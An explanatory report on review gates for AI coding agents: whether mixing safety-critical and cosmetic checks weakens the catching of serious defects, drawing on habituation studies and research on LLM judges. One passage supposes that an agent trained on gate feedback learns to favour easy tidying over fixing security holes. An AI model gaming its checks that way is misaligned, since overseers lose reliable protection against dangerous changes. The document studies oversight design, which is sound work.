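# Separating safety-critical from cosmetic checks in the automated review of AI agents

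## What does a review gate check, and which checks are safety-critical?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands and send messages. Organizations that give agents real work usually want that work inspected before it takes effect. A gate is the point where a program or a person inspects what the agent has done or is about to do, and then accepts it, returns it or stops it. A check is a single test that the gate applies, such as a rule about line length, a scan for leaked passwords or a question put to another model.

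Software teams used review gates long before AI agents existed. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976, in which work passed only after inspectors had verified all corrections against a checklist. Programs later took over much of the routine work. Vasilescu and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found automated builds and tests in more than 90% of the GitHub projects they analysed. Agents have since made code easier to write, so the same gates now have to handle far more of it.

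Many review gates check for both dangerous defects and untidy formatting, and a failure of either kind can hold up the work. It is an open question whether mixing these checks weakens protection against dangerous defects, and whether separating them would help.

### One change on its way through

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a web service's login sessions. The agent edits files, runs commands and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes into the shared code. A review gate can check the agent's work at any of these steps.

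Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach "hooks", small programs that run at fixed points in a session. In one example from Anthropic, a hook runs a formatter after every edit to standardize quotation marks and spacing. It displays nothing when it succeeds, so nobody has to make a decision. Another hook inspects each command before it runs and blocks any that contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. When a fixed rule isn't enough, a hook can call a "judge", a language model used to decide whether work meets stated criteria. The judge returns true or false with a reason, which goes to the agent as an instruction or to the user as a warning, depending on the hook.

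More checks run once the pull request is open. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) lists automated tests, static analysis (examining code without running it), security scans and dependency checks as the central gates for AI-written code, because such code can look plausible without being correct or secure. Tests written by the same model as the code deserve some suspicion, since both may rest on the same mistaken assumptions.

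An AI reviewer may then also read the change. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents each search for a different class of problem. A further step tests their findings against the code's behaviour, and the service posts those that pass as comments ranked by severity. In the sample output, which fits the login example, one finding is marked "Important" because a token refresh conflicts with logout and leaves old sessions active. The other, marked "Nit", is a function that returns 0 when its input is malformed.

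*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes a gate that can take submissions other than code, such as a document revision, a firmware image or the manufacturing files for a circuit board. Document reviews can also mix serious and cosmetic findings, because an editor can always find more prose to polish. Anthropic suggests opening a review with a tally such as "2 factual, 4 style", so that the author immediately knows what kinds of changes are needed.

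### How results become a decision

The simplest rule is to block on any failure. When several Claude Code hooks check the same command, they all finish running and the most restrictive decision applies. From most to least restrictive, the decisions are deny, defer, ask and allow.

Other gates use a severity threshold. GitHub's *Preventing code quality issues from reaching your default branch* describes a pull request with findings labelled Error, Warning and Note. The administrator has set the threshold at "Warning and above", so Errors and Warnings are blocking findings, which stop the merge until someone fixes or dismisses them. Notes are advisory, so the gate only displays them. At the strictest setting, Notes block too, and a suggestion for a minor improvement stops a merge just as a likely failure does.

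Some gates are only advisory. Anthropic's reviewer always returns a neutral result and never blocks a merge by itself, but it publishes the number of findings at each severity, which a team's own pipeline can use to block merges.

A judge may also score work against a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted. Additive scoring sums the points, so criteria can offset each other. If the pass mark is 85 out of 100 and security is worth 10, a change that fails security completely can still pass with 90. Conjunctive scoring gives credit only if the work meets all the criteria in a group. Koch's conjunctive gate requires sufficient evidence, a sufficiently independent verifier, valid authority, a decision on every risk and valid exceptions. He also rules out letting a passing result mask a failing one on the same claim.

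Designers have to choose what happens when a check itself breaks. Under GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection* rules, a merge stays blocked while a required scan is still running or if nobody has configured the tool. A Claude Code hook that crashes usually shows an error notice and lets the action proceed, unless the user has set it to block on failure. That default suits a formatter, but if a check on destructive commands crashed, it could let one run.

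An override is a decision to go ahead despite a warning or block. GitHub lets anyone with write access dismiss a code-quality finding by giving a reason; the merge can then go ahead, and the finding joins a backlog. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lets repository administrators bypass its required security scan, and starts with an "evaluate" mode in which a failed scan is visible but does not prevent merging. A hard stop is a block that the person facing it cannot override. Claude Code has a version of this, in which a hook that returns "allow" cannot lift a prohibition that the company's administrators have set. Koch would permit some waivers, but only for an exact version of the work and for a limited time.

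Organizations also restrict who may accept the work. On GitHub, someone other than the person who asked the Copilot agent for a pull request must give the required approval. Copilot's own reviews used to be comments with no effect on merging, but GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators may let Copilot's approvals count. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths. They could, for instance, let Copilot approve changes to the help pages but not to the payment code, which would roughly sort work by how much harm a mistake would do.

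### Sorting checks by consequence

A check is safety-critical if a problem it misses could cause serious or irreversible harm. Cosmetic checks cover form, such as formatting or naming, where a missed problem causes little harm and is easy to fix.

Safety engineers have long drawn the upper boundary this way. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment and its software, sorts accidents into four levels of severity. "Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. The lower two levels are "Marginal" and "Negligible". Anything whose failure could reach the top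 two levels counts as safety-critical, however unlikely the accident. The dollar figures suit weapons programmes better than web services, but the Department allows programmes to adapt the definitions with formal approval. The two criteria behind the levels, how much damage would follow and whether anyone could undo it, carry over well.

Anthropic's sample instructions for its code reviewer similarly reserve "Important" for findings that would break behaviour, leak data or block a rollback (a return to the previous version), and rate style and naming issues no higher than "Nit". "Important" is still a broad label, covering both "incorrect logic" and leaked personal data.

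Ordinary correctness checks fall between safety-critical and cosmetic ones. If a test misses a bug in the sort order of a sales report, users see a wrongly ordered list until someone notices and fixes it. That does more harm than a badly named variable but much less than a leaked customer database. The same kind of test becomes safety-critical when the code it covers moves money or controls a machine.

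A tool's name is therefore a poor guide to whether its checks are safety-critical or cosmetic. *Goto fail*, a bug found in 2014 in a widely used security library, made the software accept invalid certificates, the credentials websites use to prove their identity. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Google's linter (a program that enforces coding conventions) would have caught the bug with a rule that braces must follow every "if". The rule looks cosmetic, but failing to enforce it in that file exposed users to impostor websites.

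Reversibility is also an imperfect guide to which checks are safety-critical. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because a model classified each action without seeing the rest of the session, but it suggests that only a small share of actions most need a strict gate. Even some of those may do no lasting harm, since a typing error in a sent email can't be undone but hardly matters.

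### Severity, confidence and urgency

Severity is how bad the result would be if the finding is real and nobody acts on it. Confidence is how likely the finding is to be real. A string in a test file that resembles the master key to a company's servers has high severity and low confidence, because a real key there would be a disaster but the string is probably a dummy value. A misspelt variable name has low severity and high confidence. The Arch Linux manual page for Bandit, a security scanner, lists separate filters for severity and confidence.

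Urgency is how soon someone must act. A flaw that will expose customer records only when a feature goes live in three months is severe, but fixing it can wait a week. A typo in a press release due out in ten minutes needs fixing immediately, even though it is minor. Anthropic's reviewer has a separate tag, "Pre-existing", for bugs that were in the code before the current change. Such a bug may be severe, but holding up an unrelated change will not fix it.

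Common labels blur these distinctions. GitHub defines an Error as a high-severity issue that is "likely to cause" bugs or failures, so the label combines severity with likelihood. The Department of Defense deliberately combines severity with the probability of an accident to obtain a level of risk. In its matrix, a catastrophic accident that is very improbable and a negligible one that happens constantly are both "Medium", so a gate that sorted findings by that label alone would put them in the same queue.

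Tiering means sorting findings by severity and treating each level differently. GitHub supports a form of it, with one blocking threshold for a scanner's ordinary alerts and another for its security alerts. People still have to assign the levels, and they may disagree. In the process Anthropic recommends, a team's technical lead writes down what counts as "Important".

### A thousand changes

In a hypothetical queue that mixes safety-critical and cosmetic checks, agents submit 1,000 changes, 10 of which contain a serious defect. The safety-critical check catches 9 of them, so its miss rate (the share of real problems it lets through) is 10%. It also raises about 10 false alarms, so its precision (the share of its findings that are real) is about 9 in 19. Cosmetic checks add another 400 blocks to the queue.

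| | One mixed queue | Separate safety queue |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 419 | 19 |
| Serious defects among them | 9 | 9 |
| Serious defects as a share of blocks | about 2% | about 47% |
| Serious defects that slip through | 1 | 1 |

The detectors are identical in both columns. At two minutes a block, the mixed queue takes a reviewer about 14 hours and the safety queue takes 38 minutes, though somebody still has to fix the 400 cosmetic findings, automate the fixes or leave them unfixed. If a formatter silently repaired 350 of them, the mixed queue would shrink to 69 blocks, of which 13% would be serious defects.

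If all 400 cosmetic findings are correct, 409 of the 419 blocks are real and the mixed queue has a precision of about 98%, so the 2% does not mean a high rate of false alarms. A team that tracked only precision would think its gate was excellent. Google's engineers, however, call a finding an effective false positive if the developer took no positive action on it, whether or not it was correct. If developers override 300 of the cosmetic blocks and change nothing, the queue has at least 300 effective false positives.

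This arithmetic doesn't prove that mixing safety-critical and cosmetic checks does harm, because a reviewer who read every block with equal care would find the same nine defects in either queue. Mixing them does harm only if it changes how reviewers or agents behave, and there are three suspected ways it might.

One is diluted attention. Reviewers, whether people or judges, who have 419 blocks to clear examine each less closely or spend their effort on the easy ones, and pass a defect they would have noticed among 19. Kamalı and colleagues cite a finding that reviewers with AI assistance report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity defects, and infer that the assistance can draw attention towards easier problems. This is consistent with diluted attention but doesn't establish it, since the reviewers did not catch fewer serious defects than before.

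Habitual override takes longer to develop because it comes from habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. A developer who has rightly dismissed a few hundred complaints about spacing may start to dismiss blocks before reading them, including a block for leaked passwords.

A review gate's results can misdirect an agent's optimization. Gates often send their results back to the agent so it can try again, and developers can train models on those results. If tidying a file earns as much credit as closing a security hole and is easier, the agent may learn to prioritize tidying over security.

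Each of these three effects can occur without the others, so each needs its own evidence. A new reviewer can miss a defect in a long list before forming any habit of overriding findings. A fully automated pipeline has no human reviewers to form that habit, but its agents may still optimize for points that are easy to earn. To test for diluted attention, an experimenter would hold the detectors fixed, vary the number of trivial findings, and count the serious ones that reviewers miss. Testing for habitual override requires records of the same people over weeks or months. Testing for misdirected optimization requires comparing what agents produce under gates that are scored differently.

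## Do trivial warnings make people miss serious ones?

A common explanation for habituation is that the brain forms a mental model of a warning when a person first sees it, then automatically compares later warnings with that model. The person pays less attention when the match is close. Some attention returns after a rest, or when the warning changes enough that it no longer matches.

Habituation to trivial warnings becomes dangerous when it generalizes, meaning that the weakened response carries over to something new that looks similar. A developer who no longer reads complaints about spacing may also respond weakly to the first warning about a leaked password, because it comes in the same box with the same two buttons. Without generalization, habituation would do a review gate little harm, since the developer would miss only the complaints about spacing.

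Fatigue can look like generalization to an observer, but it comes from the volume of work, and a tired reviewer responds less to everything, whatever it looks like. A distinctive design for the password warning should counter generalization but does little for a tired reviewer, who needs fewer findings or a break.

### The same dialog with different contents

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, measured habituation with a deliberately dull task. Online workers dismissed a pop-up by clicking "Yes" until its text changed and told them to click "No" instead. Depending on the worker, the change came after one, three or 20 ordinary dialogs, or after 150 seconds of clicking. With a plain dialog, the proportion who responded to the change fell by a factor of three as exposure increased. The researchers also tested designs that made people interact with the changing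 text, for instance by moving the cursor across it to activate the "Yes" button. With two of these designs, the response rate did not fall with more exposure.

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment with the original software but left out the 150-second group. The share of people who responded to the change in the plain dialog again fell with repetition, from 28% after one exposure to 15% after 20, compared with 47% and 21% in 2014. The sweeping design's response rate had stayed between 55% and 58% at every level of exposure in 2014, but in the rerun it fell from 55% after one dialog to 37% after 20. Its response rate was still higher than the plain dialog's throughout, so making people handle the text does help, but the claim that it resists habituation altogether looks too strong.

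Participants in these experiments lost nothing by clicking the wrong button, whereas a developer who lets a leaked password through may be held responsible. Busse and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 1,236 participants, in which mistakes appeared to cost money. Each properly signed message that a participant accepted added 2.5 or 10 cents to a bonus, and accepting one signed "Unknown" erased the bonus, though everyone could in fact collect the full amount afterwards. Compared with a group that had no bonus, the 2.5-cent payment reduced the share of unsafe choices by 12 percentage points and the 10-cent payment reduced it by 14. When the dialog was plain, starting with 20 routine dialogs instead of one raised the share of unsafe choices by 16 points.

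So stakes of a few cents offset much of the effect. The 16 points cannot be attributed to habituation alone, because people who started with 20 routine dialogs also saw few dangerous ones afterwards, while about half of the later dialogs were dangerous for those who started with one. A mixed review queue also combines repeated routine warnings with rare serious ones.

### Three weeks of permission requests

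An experiment with a few minutes of rapid clicking may exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 102 students for 15 weekdays as they downloaded and ranked phone apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. Some were harmless, such as setting an alarm, and others were clearly unacceptable, such as deleting the user's photos or selling their browsing data. The students had passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse, so ignorance of the rules did not explain their wrong choices.

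The notice always looked the same for 55 of the students, who refused 87% of the risky apps at the start of the three weeks and 55% at the end. The other 47 saw a notice whose design and animations kept changing. They also began at 87% but ended at 76%. On average, the students saw fewer than five notices a day, too few to tire anyone, and about a third of the notices listed a risky permission.

Boredom could explain part of the decline, since the students were working for course credit and up to $40. But the group with the changing notice did the same chore over the same weeks, and their refusals fell by 11 points instead of 32. Seeing an identical notice each time therefore seems to account for most of the decline.

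A smaller experiment in the same paper measured attention directly. Fifteen people viewed security warnings and other software images in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Their gaze settled on an average of 9.1 places per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered a little overnight, but not fully. Brain activity and eye movements both declined more slowly for warnings whose appearance changed.

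The app store resembled a mixed gate in that harmless and dangerous requests arrived in the same kind of notice. But no group saw only the dangerous requests, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall the harmless ones caused.

### A warning that people have never seen before

To test for generalization, an experimenter must habituate people to one thing and then show them another. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) did this with 600 online workers, who sorted web images of Batman into photographs and cartoons. They had ten seconds for each image and believed mistakes would reduce their pay. After each image, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it.

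Half the participants saw a security message in place of the score after their first image, before any notification. The rest saw it after their fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 notifications. The message took one of four forms, copied from the Firefox browser. A request for the user's location looked most like the score notification, followed by a request to install a browser extension. A prompt to save a program and a prompt to open a spreadsheet containing macros (small embedded programs) looked quite different. Each group had about 60 people. The experimenters recorded whether participants clicked through the message, how quickly they responded and how fast they moved the mouse, treating faster movement as a sign of less attention.

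Converting their odds into percentages gives the following picture.

| Security message | Clicked through when it came first | Clicked through after 14 notifications | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location request (most similar) | 25% | 46% | 2.60 (1.20 to 5.62) |
| Extension request (similar) | 25% | 39% | 1.95 (0.89 to 4.24) |
| Save a program (different) | 3% | 3% | 1.00 (0.14 to 7.34) |
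| Open a spreadsheet with macros (different) | 13% | 8% | 0.59 (0.18 to 1.92) |

To test for fatigue, the fifth form of the message showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. How they handled the duck did not differ to a statistically significant degree between those who had seen 15 images and those who had seen one, which suggests that the 14 notifications had not simply tired people or put them in the habit of dismissing whatever popped up. Their mouse movements were slightly slower, if anything, whereas those of people who saw security messages were about 37% faster. People answered the location request about 1.1 seconds sooner after 14 notifications than when it came first. For the duck, the difference was about 0.2 seconds, which could easily be chance.

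This is good evidence against fatigue over a task of about five minutes, but it doesn't show how a reviewer would respond four hours into a queue. Vance and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have become absorbed in the sorting or learned where to click.

The evidence that similarity drives the effect is weaker than the table suggests. The four messages differed in what they requested as well as in how they looked, and people may be warier of saving an unknown program than of sharing their location. So few people clicked through the save prompt that the experiment could have missed a large change. The result for the extension request is significant only on a one-sided test. The response times mostly fit the similarity account, but people also answered the save prompt about half a second faster after seeing the notifications (p = 0.021), a change the paper treats as no effect.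 In the breakdown by message type, mouse movement sped up less for the two similar messages than for the two different ones, which is the opposite of what the similarity account predicts.

In a second paper, *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) found more support for similarity. Two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment again showed that habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings, and that designers can reduce the effect by making warnings look different or require a different response. They add that the carry-over is unconscious and may occur even in people who can tell a warning from a notification. If that holds for review comments, a label such as "Important" may not be enough on its own, because a reviewer could understand the label and still only glance at the comment, as they did with the last fifty.

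### When a model writes the comments

Review comments take longer to read than pop-ups, and a reviewer also has to look for defects that no tool has flagged. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested that kind of work and found that reviewers with AI assistance reported more minor issues but no additional serious ones, the finding cited by Kamalı and colleagues.

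The researchers planted 48 faults in 12 small programs of 75 to 528 lines. The faults included duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, they worked unaided. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or extend. In the third, they started from a review that listed all the planted faults and nothing else. The researchers had written this review but told the developers it was generated automatically.

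| | Unaided | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

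Developers who started from GPT-4's review wrote longer reports but found no more of the planted faults. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, though they did not agree closely. The planted faults averaged 2.2, and GPT-4's additional issues averaged 1.6. One of those additional comments praised a method's logic and suggested that it might benefit from explanatory comments. GPT-4 missed that another function converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. Starting from GPT-4's review also did not save the developers time or make them more confident.

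Tufano and colleagues think that the GPT-4 review developers were given steered their search. These developers seem to have added about 4.7 issues of their own (the issues in their final reviews minus those they kept from GPT-4), compared with 7.7 when developers worked unaided. They also concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had marked. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average. If developers had searched as thoroughly as they did unaided, and their finds had been independent of GPT-4's, the two together would have found roughly 70%.

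That figure is an upper estimate, because some faults are easy for both people and models to find. If GPT-4 had found only faults that the developers would have spotted anyway, the total would have stayed at 50% even without steering. The narrower spread of comments is evidence of steering, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the shortfall steering explains. It also doesn't show that the two conditions were equal. The estimated odds of finding a planted fault were almost identical with and without GPT-4's review, but with so few reviews, the true odds could plausibly have been half or twice as high with it.

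These results are hard to apply to a gate that mixes serious and trivial checks, because GPT-4's review both included minor comments and left out more than half of the planted faults. Developers may have missed the omitted faults because the minor comments distracted them, or because they trusted the list to be complete. Only distraction would be evidence that trivial warnings make people miss serious ones. The "serious" issues were also mild for a safety-critical check. Most of the planted faults concerned structure or documentation, and none of the programs handled anything as sensitive as payments or patients.

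GPT-4 is now an old model, and it worked from a one-sentence prompt. A current reviewer would probably find more of the planted faults, which would bring its users' results closer to those in the right-hand column of the table. Developers in that column accepted essentially everything on the list, which was fine because the list was correct and contained all the planted faults. But they still commented on fewer different lines than the unaided group, so a better model may not stop developers from focusing on the lines the list mentions.

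Later research on AI-assisted review has tended to measure things other than whether reviewers miss serious defects. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers could either start with an AI review or ask for help as they went. They generally preferred the AI to lead, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. That preference is hard to reconcile with Tufano and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers see the automated review only after submitting their own comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) covers how developers respond to agents' comments, including how developers' experience affects whether they resolve them. Resolution rates can help identify effective false positives, but they can't reveal defects that both the agent and the developer overlooked.

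### From pop-ups to agent review

The warning studies apply most directly to an agent's requests for permission. Suppose a coding agent uses the same approval box to ask about running tests and deleting a database. Like the students in the app store, the developer sees a long run of harmless requests and an occasional dangerous one that looks just like them. A developer has more to lose than a student, and the bonus experiment suggests that this will help. It probably won't remove the problem, since some people kept making unsafe choices with their own money apparently at risk.

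Habituation to security pop-ups is only a loose guide to how reviewers treat comments on a pull request. The wording of comments varies, so each one matches the reviewer's mental model less closely. Reading them is also the reviewer's main job, whereas a security pop-up usually interrupts something else. But the comments on a page tend to share a layout, and a reviewer who sorts them by their first few words could still habituate to the pattern.

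This research suggests two design changes that are easy to confuse. The app-store experiment varied the appearance of every notice, safe or risky, which slowed habituation but didn't indicate which notices mattered. The second *Fog of Warnings* paper supports making security warnings look or work differently from everyday notifications. A review gate might show a leaked password on its own screen, for example, and ask the developer to select the exposed line before going on. That screen would have to stay rare, because if a team used it for two hundred findings a week, its developers would presumably habituate to it as well.

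Neither change helps with a serious defect that no check has found. In the earlier calculation, the separate safety queue held 19 blocks, which covered nine of the ten serious defects. A reviewer with only 19 blocks to read would probably read each more carefully, but might also assume the list covered every serious defect and stop looking for others. The developers who received a complete review commented on fewer lines, which gives some reason to worry about this. Tufano and colleagues propose having reviewers record their own concerns before they see the gate's findings, which would guard against the problem but take some extra time.

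None of these experiments compares a mixed queue with a separated one while keeping the serious findings the same. Hospitals that sort drug alerts by severity offer a closer comparison, though prescribing is a different task from reviewing code. The design that Tufano and colleagues used could test this for code with only two more groups. Both would receive every planted fault and a dozen correct but trivial comments, one group in a single list and the other in two lists, with the serious faults first. If the single-list group dropped or overlooked more planted faults than developers who received the complete review without the trivial comments, those comments would be the cause. Comparing the two new groups would then show how much of that loss separation can prevent.

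## Do trivial criteria make an AI reviewer less accurate on serious ones?

Trivial criteria could make an AI judge less accurate on serious ones when it checks both in a single call. If one prompt lists a check for a security hole and 29 style checks, the judge may reason less about the security hole or let the tidiness of the code sway its verdict. A judge that starts each review in a fresh call doesn't remember earlier reviews, so it can't get used to them and pay less attention, as a person would.

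A judge can check a change against the whole rubric in one call and return a verdict on every criterion, or it can check one criterion per call and look at the change afresh each time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric's criteria as mutually independent units. Separate calls guarantee that independence because the judge never sees two criteria together, but with a single call it is only an assumption.

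### What a 30-criterion gate costs

If a gate has 30 criteria, checking each in a separate call takes 30 requests instead of one, but it does not cost 30 times as much. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three inexpensive commercial models both ways on the same material. Separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Much of the cost is for the text a judge writes, including its reasoning, and the judge has to write something about each criterion either way. Some providers also offer prompt caching, which means they charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have recently processed the same opening.

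Those items had at most ten criteria and were mostly short texts. A code change can be much longer, and with 30 separate calls the judge has to read it 30 times. The estimates below are for 1,000 changes of 10,000 tokens each, plus 2,000 tokens of instructions (tokens are the fragments of text that providers bill by). They use Luna's prices and its average output per criterion in each mode.

| How the judge runs | Requests per change | Cost per 1,000 changes |
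|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one call | 1 | about $7 |
| Security criterion alone, the other 29 together | 2 | about $9 |
| 30 separate calls, change cached | 30 | about $16 |
| 30 separate calls, change not cached | 30 | about $80 |

Caching covers the change only if the prompt puts the change before the criterion, so that every call about the same change starts with the same text. Rao and Callison-Burch's software put the criterion first, so almost all of Luna's calls were billed at full price for the text under review. A team that only wants to separate style criteria from its security criterion can use two calls, which cost about a third more than one.

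### Verdicts that shift with the other criteria

Researchers at Peking University and Tencent use "rubric interference" to describe what happens when a model's verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt, even though the response under review stays the same. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), they tested four fairly small open models (Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3). The models judged medical conversations from HealthBench against yes/no criteria, scientific answers from ResearchQA on a scale of 0 to 4, and general responses from FLASK on a scale of 1 to 5.

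The researchers compared the verdict on each criterion alone with the verdict on the same criterion in a list of up to ten. They also shuffled the list and added criteria from unrelated conversations. These changes had the following effects on Qwen3-32B, the largest model.

| What changed in the prompt | HealthBench verdicts that changed | ResearchQA scores that changed |
|---|---|---|
| One other criterion added | 11% | 16% |
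| Three others added | 12% | 24% |
| Seven others added | 12% | 24% |
| Same criteria, shuffled | 10% | 26% |
| Unrelated criteria added to the list | 11% | 27% |

Chance explains little of this, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated an evaluation. The paper's headline figure is that only 36% of HealthBench responses kept every verdict when Qwen3-32B moved from separate calls to one. That share can be low even when most individual verdicts stay the same. If each verdict has a one-in-nine chance of changing, only about 30% of responses with ten criteria will keep all ten verdicts.

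On the yes/no criteria, which most resemble a gate's, adding one companion criterion changed about as many verdicts as adding seven. Shuffling the list changed about as many as adding irrelevant criteria. The judge seems to be sensitive to prompt changes in general rather than running out of attention. If so, 30 style criteria may do little more harm than three, though none of the lists tested was as long as 30. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, fits this explanation less well, since it changed 20% of its HealthBench verdicts with one companion and 27% with seven.

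The order in which a judge writes its analyses may be part of the cause. In a single call, it analyses the criteria one after another, so later analyses can draw on earlier ones. When Qwen3-14B wrote its second analysis, about 17% of its attention (a measure of how heavily a model draws on each part of the text) went to the first, though this average comes from only ten samples. Putting the security criterion first would at least stop the judge from writing about style before it analyses security.

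When judging criteria together changes a verdict, the new verdict can be more accurate. In one FLASK example, Qwen3-14B scored an answer 3 out of 5 for factual support when it judged that criterion alone, but 2 when it judged all three criteria together. Its comprehension score rose from 3 to 4. On HealthBench, the two larger Qwen models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they judged criteria separately, by 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The two smallest models agreed with it more often when they judged the whole rubric at once, by 2.4 and 4.4 points. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, so agreement with it is only a rough test of accuracy, but these results give no general reason to prefer judging criteria separately.

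### Which mode is more accurate?

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, found that judges were much more accurate with separate calls. Their benchmark contains 3,486 yes/no judgments about whether a model's response met one criterion of its instructions. They ran two judges on a subset of these in both modes, with and without asking for reasons before the verdict. The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on criteria the response met and criteria it did not, so guessing scores 50%.

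| Judge | Whole checklist | Separate calls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, verdict only | 63.4% | 75.5% | 12.1 points |
| GPT-4.1, reasons first | 70.4% | 82.2% | 11.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, verdict only | 61.0% | 69.0% | 8.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasons first | 69.9% | 77.4% | 7.5 points |

The way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark probably exaggerates the difference. They had four models judge whole checklists and kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The same models then judged those criteria one at a time, and where all four agreed, their answer became the correct label. The benchmark therefore leaves out criteria that are easy to judge from a whole checklist, and takes many of its labels from separate judgments. Two people who labelled a sample of 160 items agreed with the benchmark on 85%.

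When GPT-4.1 gave reasons first, separate calls improved its accuracy by 26 points on conversations with several turns but by less than 2 points on system prompts (standing instructions that apply to a whole conversation). Most of the benchmark's system-prompt items come from a source that averages almost ten criteria per checklist, so the improvement there should have been large if long checklists were the main problem.

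Rao and Callison-Burch found no consistent advantage in judging a whole rubric at once or each criterion in a separate call. They tested three models on nine sets of existing human judgments, 5,003 in total, ranging from chemistry answers to essays by English learners. Only four of the 27 comparisons showed a significant difference. Judging the whole rubric at once was more accurate on the learner essays, by about 6 points for both Luna and Gemini. Separate calls were more accurate by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to everyday questions, and by 4.5 points for Gemini on chatbot replies. Only the two essay results remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons. On the two sets with only yes/no criteria, the two methods were equivalent to within 5 points for all three models.

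These results also show interference. On the items that Rao and Callison-Burch ran again, Luna's verdict differed between the two modes 23% of the time, compared with 14% between two identical whole-rubric runs. Luna also used only about half as many reasoning tokens when it judged the whole rubric, so each criterion received less reasoning. Neither the extra changes nor the reduced reasoning made its verdicts less accurate overall.

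For someone designing a gate today, this comparison deserves more weight than Pan and colleagues' results, because it used newer models and human labels and did not select items by disagreement between judges. But it did not include code, and it averaged over serious and trivial criteria together. A gate could therefore become more accurate about naming and less accurate about leaked passwords while its average stayed the same.

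### Halo effects

In a halo effect, a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities. A judge strongly prone to this would be too lenient about security when the code is tidy and too harsh when it is messy. Thirty style criteria might make the effect worse by keeping the judge's attention on tidiness.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in models that scored student essays. Halo here is the correlation that remains among a judge's scores for separate qualities after a statistical model accounts for the essay's quality, each criterion's difficulty and the judge's general strictness. In an initial comparison, halo was 0.26 on average for the models and 0.15 for human raters, but the models had scored Portuguese essays and the people English ones. When 11 models scored two sets of the English essays on the same qualities as the human raters,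 the models showed less halo than the human raters did.

| English essays | Models' halo, range (median) | Two human raters' halo |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater. Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved, partly because the second comparison was unplanned and made in response to the first. The measure is also unstable, since the same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only people.

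Matching human raters is a low standard for a security gate if human raters have a considerable halo themselves. Scoring each quality in a separate call does seem to reduce the halo. When six of the cheaper models did this for the Portuguese essays, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. This doesn't show that their scores became more accurate, and learner essays were the one set on which Rao and Callison-Burch found a robust advantage for judging the whole rubric together.

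### Long lists of instructions

Research on instruction load gives another reason to worry about long rubrics, though it tested how well models follow instructions, not how well they judge. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini lists of rules for replacing words in a meaningless text, so that a program could check every replacement. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When the text was as dense as possible with words to replace, the limit fell to 18 or 19.

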